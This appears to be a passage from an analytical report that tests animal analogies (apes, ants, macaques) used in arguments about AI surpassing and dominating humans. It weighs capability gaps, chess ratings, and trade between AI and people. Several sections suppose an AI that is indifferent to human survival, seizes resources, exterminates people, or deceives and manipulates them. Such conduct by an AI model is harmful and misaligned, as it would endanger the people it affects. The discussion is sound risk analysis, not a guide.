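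Hunters could have wiped out a species without killing many animals each year. Suppose a population of a million can grow by at most 3 per cent a year and hunters kill 4 per cent. The population shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, too slowly for anyone to notice, but after a thousand years only about 43 animals are left. In many places, the most likely explanation is that hunting finished off populations that a changing climate had already reduced.

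That would mean people dominated other species without farms, writing or metal. This counts against Chapman's dates but not his explanation, because these hunters depended on spears, fire and clothing that no individual could have invented alone. Their power also had limits. People lived alongside gorillas and chimpanzees in Africa for tens of thousands of years without, as far as anyone knows, bringing them close to extinction. The guns, logging roads and mines that now threaten gorillas are recent.

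### Steps from zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding concludes from this history that the comparison between apes and humans cannot tell us much about humans and AI. He argues that two differences separate people today from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which lets people express and develop complex ideas, and technology that builds on earlier technology. In both cases humans went from having none to having some, a step from zero to one that he says "cannot be repeated". For example, physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so an AI could only make the predictions slightly better. An AI could also harvest more energy than people do, but it could not be the first to harvest energy with technology.

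He also argues that most of this change came between early humans and people today, not between chimpanzees and early humans. It happened gradually in networks of people, who used each other's knowledge to make better tools and used the tools to gain more knowledge. He therefore thinks that improving a single artificial mind is unlikely to have a comparable effect, and that one AI is unlikely to suddenly take over technological progress. He says this is no reason for complacency about AI.

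Vinding also argues that people are better placed to understand an AI than chimpanzees are to understand people. Chimpanzees have no idea what a parliament or a laboratory is, but people have physics, economics and game theory, which would apply to any AI. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who disputes the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson's reason is that goldfish don't understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans are capable of it.

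This is a real difference between the two cases, and it might help people notice a danger early and prepare for it. But people can understand something in general terms without being able to control it, just as someone can know exactly how a virus reproduces and still die from the infection.

The claim that the steps cannot be repeated is less convincing, because what counts as a step from zero to one depends on the description. Writing was such a step for people who already had language, and so was the steam engine for people who already had tools. We could instead call both improvements to existing culture, but then improvements can be enormous. If they were new steps, there have been several since language, and there may be more. Copying a skill directly from one mind to another, which Yudkowsky expects AIs to do, might be one.

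The experiments with animals raise a different problem. If bees and chimpanzees can learn from others what they could not invent alone, they have, to some degree, one of the abilities that cumulative technology depends on. Humans may have pulled ahead, as Ngo suggested, once several such abilities were good enough to work together, and a similar gap could open up again.

A difference of degree can also be decisive. When the British began to settle Tasmania in 1803, both sides had language, cumulative technology and the same kind of brain, but the British had inherited far more technology and belonged to a far larger society. Within about thirty years, violence, disease and deportation had reduced an Aboriginal population of several thousand to a few hundred, and the survivors had lost control of the island. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. The British didn't need to be more intelligent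 than the Tasmanians to take control.

### An AI that inherits human culture

When humans became powerful, chimpanzees had very little shared knowledge and no organizations. People today have plenty of both, so an AI slightly more intelligent than one person would face billions of people who can pool what they know. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of the work of many other people, and a genius alive today lives much as he does.

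Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI as intelligent as a human to achieve much by intelligence alone, or a somewhat more intelligent one to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. She thinks that AIs would normally add to shared knowledge instead of building up a private stock, and that the income from their work would go to their owners. Their power would also depend on what society allowed them to do, such as own property or hold positions of authority.

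Yet an AI does not have to start where Alice did. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) attributes human achievement to huge communities of knowledge that depend especially on written language, and notes that chatbots now seem to handle language as well as people do. Developers train these systems on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that the same program could have done much in 1950, when there was no internet to train it on. That supports the view that culture matters, but it also means that an AI can learn in months much of what humanity took thousands of years to write down. It may miss knowledge that people gain only through practice or living in a society, though Grace expects AIs to have access to much of that too. Her best guess is that they will be better than people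 at both using shared knowledge and coordinating with one another.

Direct copying of skills would also change how knowledge accumulates. In Henrich's model, a group loses skill because learners copy imperfectly. Developers can copy a trained AI exactly, so the loss α is zero and a single copy can preserve a skill. But the spread β is also zero, because identical copies contain no lucky improvements, so the skill never improves. Progress requires the copies to try different things and share the results. Current systems don't share results automatically. Somebody has to train the lesson into the next version, or the copies have to record it where others will look for it. Thousands of copies can then use a discovery that one of them made.

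Grace's argument about the Manhattan Project therefore applies well to a single AI but less well to many. A hundred thousand copies working together would be more like a society than like von Neumann alone. They would still need laboratories and materials, and at first they would have to get these from people who own them and can refuse.

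## From chimpanzee to Einstein and beyond: how large the gap to AI could be

A hundred thousand copies of an AI could be formidable even if each were only as clever as a capable person. But the comparison with apes assumes that AI could exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. Whether a gap that large is possible depends on what one measures.

### Yudkowsky's scale

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a diagram he used to draw in his lectures. He writes that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because humans only deal socially with other humans. His diagram shows a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two are very close together, and the line continues a long way to the right.

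Distance on this line means difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks they differ only by some "engine tweaks". He thinks any human differs far more from a chimpanzee than from another human.

The list of parts doesn't establish this, because chimpanzees also have all three. Genetic evidence supports his claim better. Two people typically differ in about one DNA letter in a thousand, roughly a tenth of the single-letter difference between a person and a chimpanzee. But most of those letters have little effect on the brain, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much brain designs differ.

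The diagram leaves out achievement. On a scale of contributions to physics, the village idiot and the chimpanzee would both be at zero and Einstein would be far to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievement when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He put the disagreement down to having grown up with science fiction about planet-sized computers, though he admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

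Anyone who believes in steep returns to intelligence has a particular reason to distinguish differences in design from differences in achievement. If returns are steep, the small difference in design between the village idiot and Einstein may produce a large difference in achievement. Likewise, we cannot infer how much an AI to Einstein's right could achieve from the length of the line beyond him.

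Yudkowsky also argues that evolution did not shape the human brain for research. The brain has trillions of connections, yet struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, but nobody has nearly that many. This is a fair reason to think that a mind designed for science could do better than Einstein's, but it doesn't show how much better.

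### The physical limits of brains

Comparing brains with computers gives better evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level. In the table, the figures for signals and for the brain's power use come from Carlsmith, who took the computer speeds from Bostrom's book. The other figures are round numbers for illustration.

| | Human brain | Computer | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of one component | A few hundred signals a second | 2 billion cycles a second | 10 million |
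| Speed of a signal | A few hundred metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 1 million |
| Volume | 1.4 litres | 10,000 cubic metres (a warehouse) | 7 million |
| Power | 20 watts | 100 megawatts (a large data centre) | 5 million |
| Time to produce another | 20 years to raise and educate | 1 hour to copy a trained system | 175,000 |

None of these ratios measures how much better a computer could think. The first is misleading even as a measure of raw processing. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each carried 200 signals a second, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ signals a second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so its lead would be between 9-fold and 90-fold, not ten-millionfold. The lead could be larger, because neurons seldom fire that fast, or smaller, because one signal at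 a synapse may be equivalent to many arithmetical operations. El Capitan also uses as much power as about 1.5 million brains.

Speed mainly affects the quantity of thought. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, but it would reach the same conclusions as the slower version. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, likewise doubted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a dog's mind would reach a human insight just by running faster. Speed would still matter a lot in a race or an emergency, but it would help less with an experiment that takes a month however fast the experimenter thinks.

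Size is more likely to affect the quality of thinking. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and a larger system could consider many more parts of a problem together. A much larger brain, however, would be hampered by slow nerve signals. At 100 metres a second, a signal crosses a human brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. It would take a second to cross a warehouse 100 metres long, while light would take a third of a microsecond.

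That doesn't remove the problem entirely. A processor running at 2 billion cycles a second completes nearly 700 cycles in a third of a microsecond, whereas a signal crosses a brain in less time than the shortest gap between two signals from one neuron. Relative to its processing speed, the giant computer is much less tightly connected than the brain. Engineers can work around this by giving distant parts separate jobs, but some problems don't divide up easily.

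Copying an AI also adds quantity, but it can improve the quality of the answers if someone can recognize a good one. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with 1,000 attempts and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. This works for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. It doesn't work for plans that nobody can evaluate in advance, because nobody can tell which of the 5,000 is good.

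Carlsmith also notes that computers don't tire after a few hours or decline after a few decades, and that developers can edit them much more easily than anyone can edit a brain. Editing may matter most for quality, since it allows people, or the AI itself, to look for better designs. Together, these differences make it hard to believe that the human brain is near the physical limit of intelligence, but they don't show how close developers will get to that limit or how much a better mind could accomplish at any given task.

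### A counterexample from chess

Chess is one task where we can estimate how much room there is above human ability. Vinding uses it to argue that the human range is wide and the room above it fairly narrow, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram suggests.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player is *D* points behind, their expected score per game is

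*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For *D* = 700, 10^1.75 is about 56, so *E* is about 1/57, or 1.7 per cent. In 100 games, the weaker player might get three or four draws and lose the rest.

Vinding puts a beginner's chess rating at around 300 and that of the best possible chess machine at about 3600. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, nearly 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. Vinding adds that computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Crossing the human range took more than four decades, during which computing power grew about a millionfold.

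His ceiling agrees with an estimate by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who detects cheating at chess. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports that Regan's model rates perfect play at 3600. Regan's argument in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) assumes that the best programs, with a little randomness added, would draw often enough to score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any opponent. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 15 per cent is rated about 300 points below the opponent, and a score of 10 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 380. Regan took the top program's rating to be 3226, which puts perfect play between roughly 3530 and 3610.

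Today's engines are rated well above that. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between programs, lists Stockfish 19 at 3905 and a later development version at 3914. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the leading engine at 4101 in Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. The leader on his list for another variant, Chess324, is rated 3829. Applying Regan's method to Pohl's figure would put perfect play at about 4210 to 4290.

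Eng

ine ratings don't show that engines have broken through Vinding's ceiling, because few games connect those ratings to human ones. Modern engines play almost entirely against each other, and the Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine would leave the predictions for their games unchanged. Pohl warns that his numbers are not human Elo and calls them "Celo", for computer Elo. Regan found the same problem in 2017, when one list had the top engines at around 3200 and another had them above 3400.

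Chess engines still seem to be improving. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 19 scored 63 per cent against the version from mid-2023, so the older version cannot have been playing perfectly. But Pohl starts the games from openings that favour White, which leads to fewer draws. Banks explains in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that it is hard for the best engines to outplay each other from balanced openings, so they draw often and their ratings end up close together.

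In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicts that no chess player, human or computer, will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4000. He thinks chess is a draw with good play, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing. That is a good reason to expect a ceiling on ratings, but he doesn't derive the 4000 figure.

Vinding's 700 points could therefore be too low by several hundred, but his main comparison still holds. Even with a ceiling of 4290, the gap above Carlsen's peak would be about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 2,600 between Carlsen and a beginner. Using Carlsen's current rating of 2804, his lowest since 2010 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), would barely change the comparison.

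Other games give quite different results. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,500 rating points above the best humans at Go. Its successor AlphaZero had at least as large a lead in shogi, or Japanese chess, but a lead of less than 700 in chess. Regan attributes the difference to how often chess ends in a draw. A player 1,500 points behind can expect about one win or two draws in 5,600 games. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program could play it better. How far AI could surpass humans depends on the task, and nobody has a rating scale for science or military strategy.

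Chess also shows that a gap can look small on a scale and still decide nearly every contest. A player who scores 1.7 per cent has almost no chance of winning a match, even though beginners are further behind still. But chess players start with equal armies and see the whole board, whereas an AI might start with far fewer resources than the people opposing it, and both sides would have to act on incomplete information.

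### Whether people could follow a superior mind

Vinding also objects that humans, unlike chimpanzees, already understand the world in general terms. On this view, humans have passed a threshold of understanding and could follow a much better mind's reasoning at least in outline. Vinge thought a world with superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson (1998) replies in *Incomprehensible Minds* that human language and computation seem general, and that with enough people and time "we can compute and understand just about anything important".

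This has a theoretical basis, since a person with unlimited time, pencils and paper can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can. But Hanson's condition is very demanding in practice. A person who performed one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to repeat what a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second does in one second. Eight billion people sharing the work and never sleeping would need about four years.

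People can understand a computer without repeating every step it takes. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star to use all its energy. Naam says he can already calculate how much computing it could do. If several such computers cooperated, their messages could not travel faster than light. Their resources would be finite, so he expects different parts to compete, and game theory and evolutionary theory can help explain how.

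In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) denies that humans are general in this way. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he lists tasks that existing programs can do but no unaided person can, such as estimating what someone looks like from a recording of their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. He also cites a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a device in the optic nerve permanently shuffles the million or so signals from an eye. The brain would never learn to see as well as it does without the device, even if the shuffling began in infancy, but a computer that treated every signal alike would be unaffected.

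These examples show that humans cannot acquire some skills, but Hanson and Naam were talking about understanding. People wrote the programs that read retinas and can explain how training works, even if they can't always say which features of the retina a program relies on. Yampolskiy also excludes computers, which matters a lot because people facing an AI would have their own.

The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem fits both views to some extent. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, far too many to work through by hand. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that nobody could read in full.

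In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 cases. More work can make a difficult argument easier to follow, as Hanson would expect, but checking every case by hand is still impractical. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can trust that proof without following each case because they understand the much simpler program that checked it.

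An AI that opposed people would not be so easy to follow. It would have no reason to submit its plans to a checker or shorten them for human readers. Chess players understand in outline why Stockfish beats them, but they can't predict its moves, and if they could they would play as well as it does. Hanson himself later softened his position somewhat. In *Singularity* (1998), he found it hard to object to Vinge's milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". That phrase seems about right for a mind far better than ours, and it implies that we would still understand such a mind much more than chimpanzees understand people.

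### The uneven abilities of current AI

AI systems are already far better than nearly everyone at some intellectual tasks. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. That was enough for a gold medal, which only about a tenth of the contestants won. Models have improved considerably since then.

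It is harder to find out how well AI judges research. Suppose a model had to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 100 pairs that experts had already labelled. Coin flips would usually match the experts' choices on between 40 and 60 pairs, so a model that matched 60 would be barely distinguishable from guessing.

Some of the experts' labels could also be wrong. In mathematics, people can settle a disagreement by going through the proof, but they have no such procedure for deciding which safety proposal is better. Researchers can therefore measure a model's skill at mathematics much more reliably than its judgement about research.

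AI far outperforms people at some tasks and still does worse at others, so it is misleading to speak of a single gap between AI and humans. Musk's talk of an AI a million times more intelligent than humans has no definite meaning without a unit of intelligence. Speed has a unit, so a computer's clock can be a million times faster than a neuron. But even Elo ratings, which measure skill at games such as chess, can't be compared this way. The scale has no natural zero, so a player rated 3000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1500.

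*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, rejects the linear model, on which all minds can be roughly ranked from less to more intelligent. It argues that even the most capable AI may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and that such failures alone do not show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent result on one kind of test does not justify assuming broad ability.

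Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks comparisons are still possible, just as a mansion can be better than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. That is fair if an AI eventually surpasses people at nearly everything. Today's systems have broad abilities but also serious gaps, and how much those gaps matter depends on the circumstances.

The unevenness is probably due partly to some work being easier to check than other work. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, and let it try thousands of times. Good judgement about which research to pursue is harder to reward, because the results may take years and experts disagree meanwhile. If this is the main cause, AI should pull ahead fastest where answers are easy to check, and more slowly in politics or long-term strategy. This is only a tendency,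 though, and developers are working to overcome it.

Anyone making the argument from apes has to show separately, for each ability that brings power, that AI could far exceed humans. This is already well supported for games such as chess and Go, and increasingly for mathematics, but success in those areas is little evidence about persuasion or military strategy. The order in which AI acquires abilities also matters. If it becomes very good at technical research before it can recognize a sound safety proposal, it may do more to help build stronger systems faster than to make them safe.

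## Ants: indifference, usefulness and trade

People who expect AI to far surpass humans often replace the ape in the comparison with an ant. Some use the ant comparison to explain how an AI could destroy people without hating them. Others reply "we don't trade with ants" to anyone who hopes that AI will trade with humanity.

### The anthill and the dam

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the anthill analogy famous in October 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher complained that classes on AI kept turning into "The Terminator Conversation", and argued that the real danger was unpredictable software with no motives. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". In his example, a person running a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but drowns them because their anthill is where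 the reservoir will be.

CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) presents Hawking's ant example as his answer to the idea that he feared an evil machine like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes nearly the same words from his last writings.

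Hawking's dam produces clean electricity, which most people want. The ants die because protecting them is not part of the engineers' goal, and an AI could likewise kill people without having a wicked goal. In another answer that day, Hawking argued that an AI would probably try to acquire more resources whatever its goal. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about power.

The engineers could probably save the anthill with an afternoon's digging. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not spare humans just because it could do so easily. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is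 $77.18. Arnault will not send you that money just because he can afford to.

German law protects several kinds of wood ant, and volunteers dig up their nests and move them before builders arrive. So indifference to ants is common but not inevitable, even across an enormous gap in intelligence. Like gorillas, the wood ants are protected because some people happened to care about them.

### What ants could do for people

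The remark about trade assumes that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take whatever they do want. Grace (2023) thinks this is broadly wrong because it treats trade as swapping objects of fixed value, when trade often creates value by matching what one side needs with what the other can do. People can kill ants and take their dirt, but they can't get services such as pipe cleaning that way.

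Grace lists about twenty jobs that ants could do. They could clear out pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks, or dig a tunnel for a new pipe without tearing up the garden. They could look for smoke or rot inside walls and sniff out explosives. She says farmers have used ants against crop pests since about the year 400. Ants could also leave people's houses, which takes no skill and would save the residents the trouble of killing them.

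To estimate whether the ants would be worth hiring, Grace assumes each ant eats 2 milligrams of food a day, a figure she took from "a random website". A million ants would then eat 2 kilograms a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 because foraging ants usually also gather food for the rest of the colony, and might want more than subsistence to give that work up.

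Grace's example of ants' work is a colony of meat ants stripping a carcass. If the colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

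Her multiplication is right, but she compares the wage for one colony with the work of another. The $5 feeds a million ants, while the 70 grams is the work of a colony whose size she doesn't give. At 2 milligrams per ant, 70 grams would feed only 35,000 ants, so unless that colony had plenty of other food, it had far fewer than a million ants. At her rate, a colony of 100,000 would cost 50 cents a day.

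The food ration looks too large as well. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.84 milligrams as the average dry weight of a soil ant. To finish the ration, an ant of that size would have to eat more than twice its own dry weight in sugar every day, though meat ants are larger than average. Correcting either figure would make ants cheaper and help Grace's case.

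The comparison with a human cleaner favours the ants less than it seems to. At $35 an hour, $5 buys about eight and a half minutes of cleaning, which may be enough to sweep a small cafeteria. Grace also leaves out the cost of supervising the ants and of losing customers who don't want to eat near them. A $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day, excluding electricity. But Grace chose the cafeteria as a job where ants have little advantage over people, and ants can crawl into cracks in walls, which no vacuum cleaner can do. Her numbers are rough guesses, but they make it plausible that people and ants could both gain from some jobs.

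### Whether language would be enough

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what to do or what it would get in return. AI, however, can communicate with people. Humans would be in the ants' position only if they were better than the AI at many tasks and the AI was willing to pay them well, but couldn't tell them so or even warn them to get out of the way.

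A commenter on the LessWrong post *comparative advantage and ai* makes a similar point about mosquitoes. People could give them stored animal blood if they agreed never to bite anyone again, and both sides would be better off. People don't make the offer because mosquitoes can't accept it, regardless of the difference in power.

The post takes the opposite view of ants. Its writer uses them to argue against the hope that comparative advantage will keep people employed, and says in the comments that a shared language with ants would not help much. A colony that could talk still couldn't report on Chinese submarines, because it has no idea what a submarine is. It also couldn't follow new orders, because ants do much the same things every day. On this view, humans might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted from them.

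Grace anticipates part of this. She thinks a useful deal needs very few shared concepts, and that "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot. That deal would work for getting ants to leave a kitchen, but not for most of the tasks on her list. To clean a cafeteria, a colony would have to recognize when the floor was clean enough and find the bin if someone had moved it, and a translator could not supply those abilities. Grace suspects that the problem may go beyond language, and that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago.

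People can communicate with ants to a limited extent. Ants follow chemical signals, and makers of ant bait exploit their taste for sugar by mixing it with a slow poison, which the workers carry home and share. People have learned just enough about what attracts ants to deceive them. An AI that could talk to people could make them an honest offer, but it could also lie to them, probably much more skilfully than people deceive ants.

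### Use without a bargain

People already get useful work from some insects, but rarely by bargaining with them. Beekeepers, for example, provide honeybees with hives, take their honey and often replace it with sugar syrup. They also breed from queens whose colonies are gentle and productive. Bees naturally make honey and pollinate crops, so beekeepers don't need to ask them to.

Whether beekeeping counts as trade depends partly on the definition. Both sides can benefit, and bees can abandon a hive that doesn't suit them. But they can't hold out for a better offer, as each side can in an ordinary trade. The beekeeper decides how much honey to leave and can replace the queen if the bees are uncooperative. Training an animal with food is closer to a bargain because the animal can refuse to perform, but the trainer still sets the terms and controls the food.

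This matters for Grace's argument because better communication might help an AI manage people more effectively instead of getting them better terms. An AI that understood people well could find out how little they would work for, or change what they wanted. Persuasion might change them fast enough to be useful, while breeding would be too slow for most purposes.

Grace is also too quick to say that people can take almost nothing of value from ants by force. She is right about labour, but people can take what ants have collected. South African farmers used to get rooibos seeds, which are hard to gather by hand, by raiding ants' stores. A skill protects a worker less when the stronger party needs only the product and not the worker's cooperation.

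### When a substitute is cheaper

Even a willing and reliable worker loses the job if something else can do it for less. People might hire ants to inspect pipes because nobody can yet build a robot as small, cheap and capable as an ant. A superintelligence might be able to build machines that match humans in these ways. Some readers of Grace's essay considered this the decisive objection. One pointed out that the machines in the film *The Matrix* wouldn't pay people to pedal generators, even if everyone pedalled faithfully, because there are more efficient ways to make electricity.

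Grace concedes that AI systems will probably at some point do everything humans can, and that humans will eventually be less useful to them than ants could be to us if we could communicate with them. But she doesn't think this has to happen by the time AI becomes very powerful. Humans are far more powerful than ants and still can't do everything ants can, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

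That is a reasonable point about timing, but being useful would not protect humans permanently. The AI would also have strong reasons to try to replace workers who were slow or expensive, or who might turn against it.

She adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth trading with if it understands a request to move. For example, we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house. Suppose the honey costs $1 a month and a bait that kills the colony costs $20. If the bait works permanently, it is cheaper after 20 months. If new ants keep arriving, the honey may remain cheaper, though feeding ants also tends to produce more of them. The offer is only useful to ants that have somewhere else to live.

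The commenters on *comparative advantage and ai* disagree about the result of this calculation for an AI. One argues that an AI would only have to kill people once, and could then use their space and energy forever. The commenter who proposed the deal with mosquitoes replies that technology can make bargains easier as well as extermination, so nobody should assume that extermination would be the better option. I agree that power alone doesn't settle the matter. But the longer the AI expects to use the resources, the more a one-time effort is worth making, and a superintelligence might plan very far ahead.

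### Four conditions for trade

The disagreement over ants involves at least four conditions, all of which must be met for a deal. The table compares ants' dealings with people to people's dealings with a superintelligence.

| Condition | Ants and people | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A signal both sides understand | Barely: people can lure ants but can't state terms | Yes: AI already uses human language |
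| The ability to keep a promise | No sign of it in ants | People can, imperfectly; whether the AI would is uncertain |
| Something worth buying | Probably, for small and awkward jobs | Yes at first; doubtful once machines do everything more cheaply |
| A reason not simply to take it | Yes for labour; usually not for land or stored food | Yes while the AI needs people or they can resist; uncertain afterwards |

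A deal has to bind both sides. If an ant colony left a kitchen in exchange for honey, it couldn't make the householder keep putting the honey out. People could at least write down an agreement with an AI and notice if the AI broke it, but by then they might be unable to do anything about it. They would also have trouble keeping their own side of the agreement. If one person in a hundred refused to honour a deal made for all 8 billion, 80 million people would be breaking it. Governments and companies do make agreements on behalf of large groups, however, which no ant colony can do.

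Grace is therefore right that the remark about ants is a poor reason to expect no trade between AI and people. Ants can't talk, plan or keep promises as people can, which is enough to explain why nobody hires them. Because ants can't bargain, we can't learn from them what happens when a weaker party can bargain but the stronger one has cheaper substitutes and could take what it wants. Someone who expects AI to have no use for people may still be right, but needs evidence about the cost of replacing them.

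Grace considers the reply that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, so ants are still an example of how the powerful treat the useless. She thinks this is "sort of right", but worries that such an unusual case could mislead people about other cases. The anthill illustrates what can happen to a creature that is in the way and has nothing to offer, but we can't learn from it whether humans will become such creatures.

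### Many ants, one nest

Despite this indifference, ants are still numerous in total. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined 489 studies and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants (20 followed by 15 zeros). They scaled up counts from samples of fallen leaves, then added estimates for ants in trees and for workers that stay in the nest. These ants contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth as much as all humans.

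Fayle and Klimes (2022) point out in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* that this is about 2.5 million ants for every person. They note that the true number may be higher because the estimate leaves out many ants that live in the soil. But it may be lower if ecologists sampled undisturbed places too often. The following year, Rosenberg and colleagues made a larger estimate of about 50 quadrillion, excluding ants in trees, with a range from 10 to 90 quadrillion.

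The comparison with ants gives little support to forecasts of human extinction. People kill huge numbers of ants but have never come close to wiping them out, and mostly have no reason to try. As this report uses the term, people dominate the ants in a particular kitchen much more clearly than they dominate ants as a whole.

But the total can hide serious losses. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of the ant species found only in Fiji are in decline. The declines began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and have accelerated over the past 300 years. Species that reached the islands recently, by contrast, are spreading. The species most sensitive to habitat disturbance have tended to fare worst.

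The number of ants worldwide makes no difference to a nest on a building site. A reservoir of 10 square kilometres covers about one part in 13 million of the world's ice-free land. If ants were spread evenly over that land, filling the reservoir would drown about 1.5 billion of them, too few for a global survey to detect. Ants elsewhere would be unaffected, but they couldn't help the flooded colonies.

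Humans would be less able than ants to absorb such losses. Ants are tiny, breed quickly and live in many places that people don't want to use. There are only about 8 billion humans, who reproduce slowly and need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate. An AI that wanted a few valleys might leave most people alone, though not those who lived in the valleys. If it wanted most of the planet's surface, most people would have nowhere to go.

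## Bartering monkeys and human treaties: whether bargaining and coordination change the outcome

Some monkeys, unlike ants, can nearly bargain with people. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques snatch glasses, sandals and phones from visitors and trade them back for food. Temple staff usually handle the exchange, offering a raw egg, a cracker or a small bag of fruit until the monkey lets go.

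### Macaques that rob tourists

For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed the robberies on 273 days in a population of 333 macaques. To learn what people most wanted back, they recorded how often anyone tried to trade for a stolen object. People tried 99 per cent of the time for electronic devices and wallets, 91 per cent for glasses and about 75 per cent for hats and shoes, but only 8 per cent for empty containers such as camera bags.

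Older monkeys seem to know this ranking. The researchers offered 15 monkeys a choice between a more valuable object (glasses or a phone) and a less valuable one (a hat or a shoe), 16 times each. Adults took the more valuable object 70 times out of 80 and adolescents 68 times. Juveniles took it 45 times, which is close to chance. Juveniles also succeeded in only 39 per cent of their attempts to steal, compared with 69 per cent for adults, though strength may explain part of that gap because some thefts involve pulling a flip-flop off someone's foot.

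Adult and adolescent monkeys received more offers of food before returning a valuable object than a less valuable one, but that may only mean that the staff tried harder to recover a phone than a hat. Adults also refused their least favourite food more often when they were holding something valuable, which is better evidence of bargaining.

The monkeys often get nothing from robbing people. For *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022), Peterson, Fuentes and Wandia watched 13 adolescent males for 197 hours. The monkeys tried to rob people 176 times, succeeded 92 times and got food 44 times. They got food for all six phones and tablets they stole, but five times people simply took an object back.

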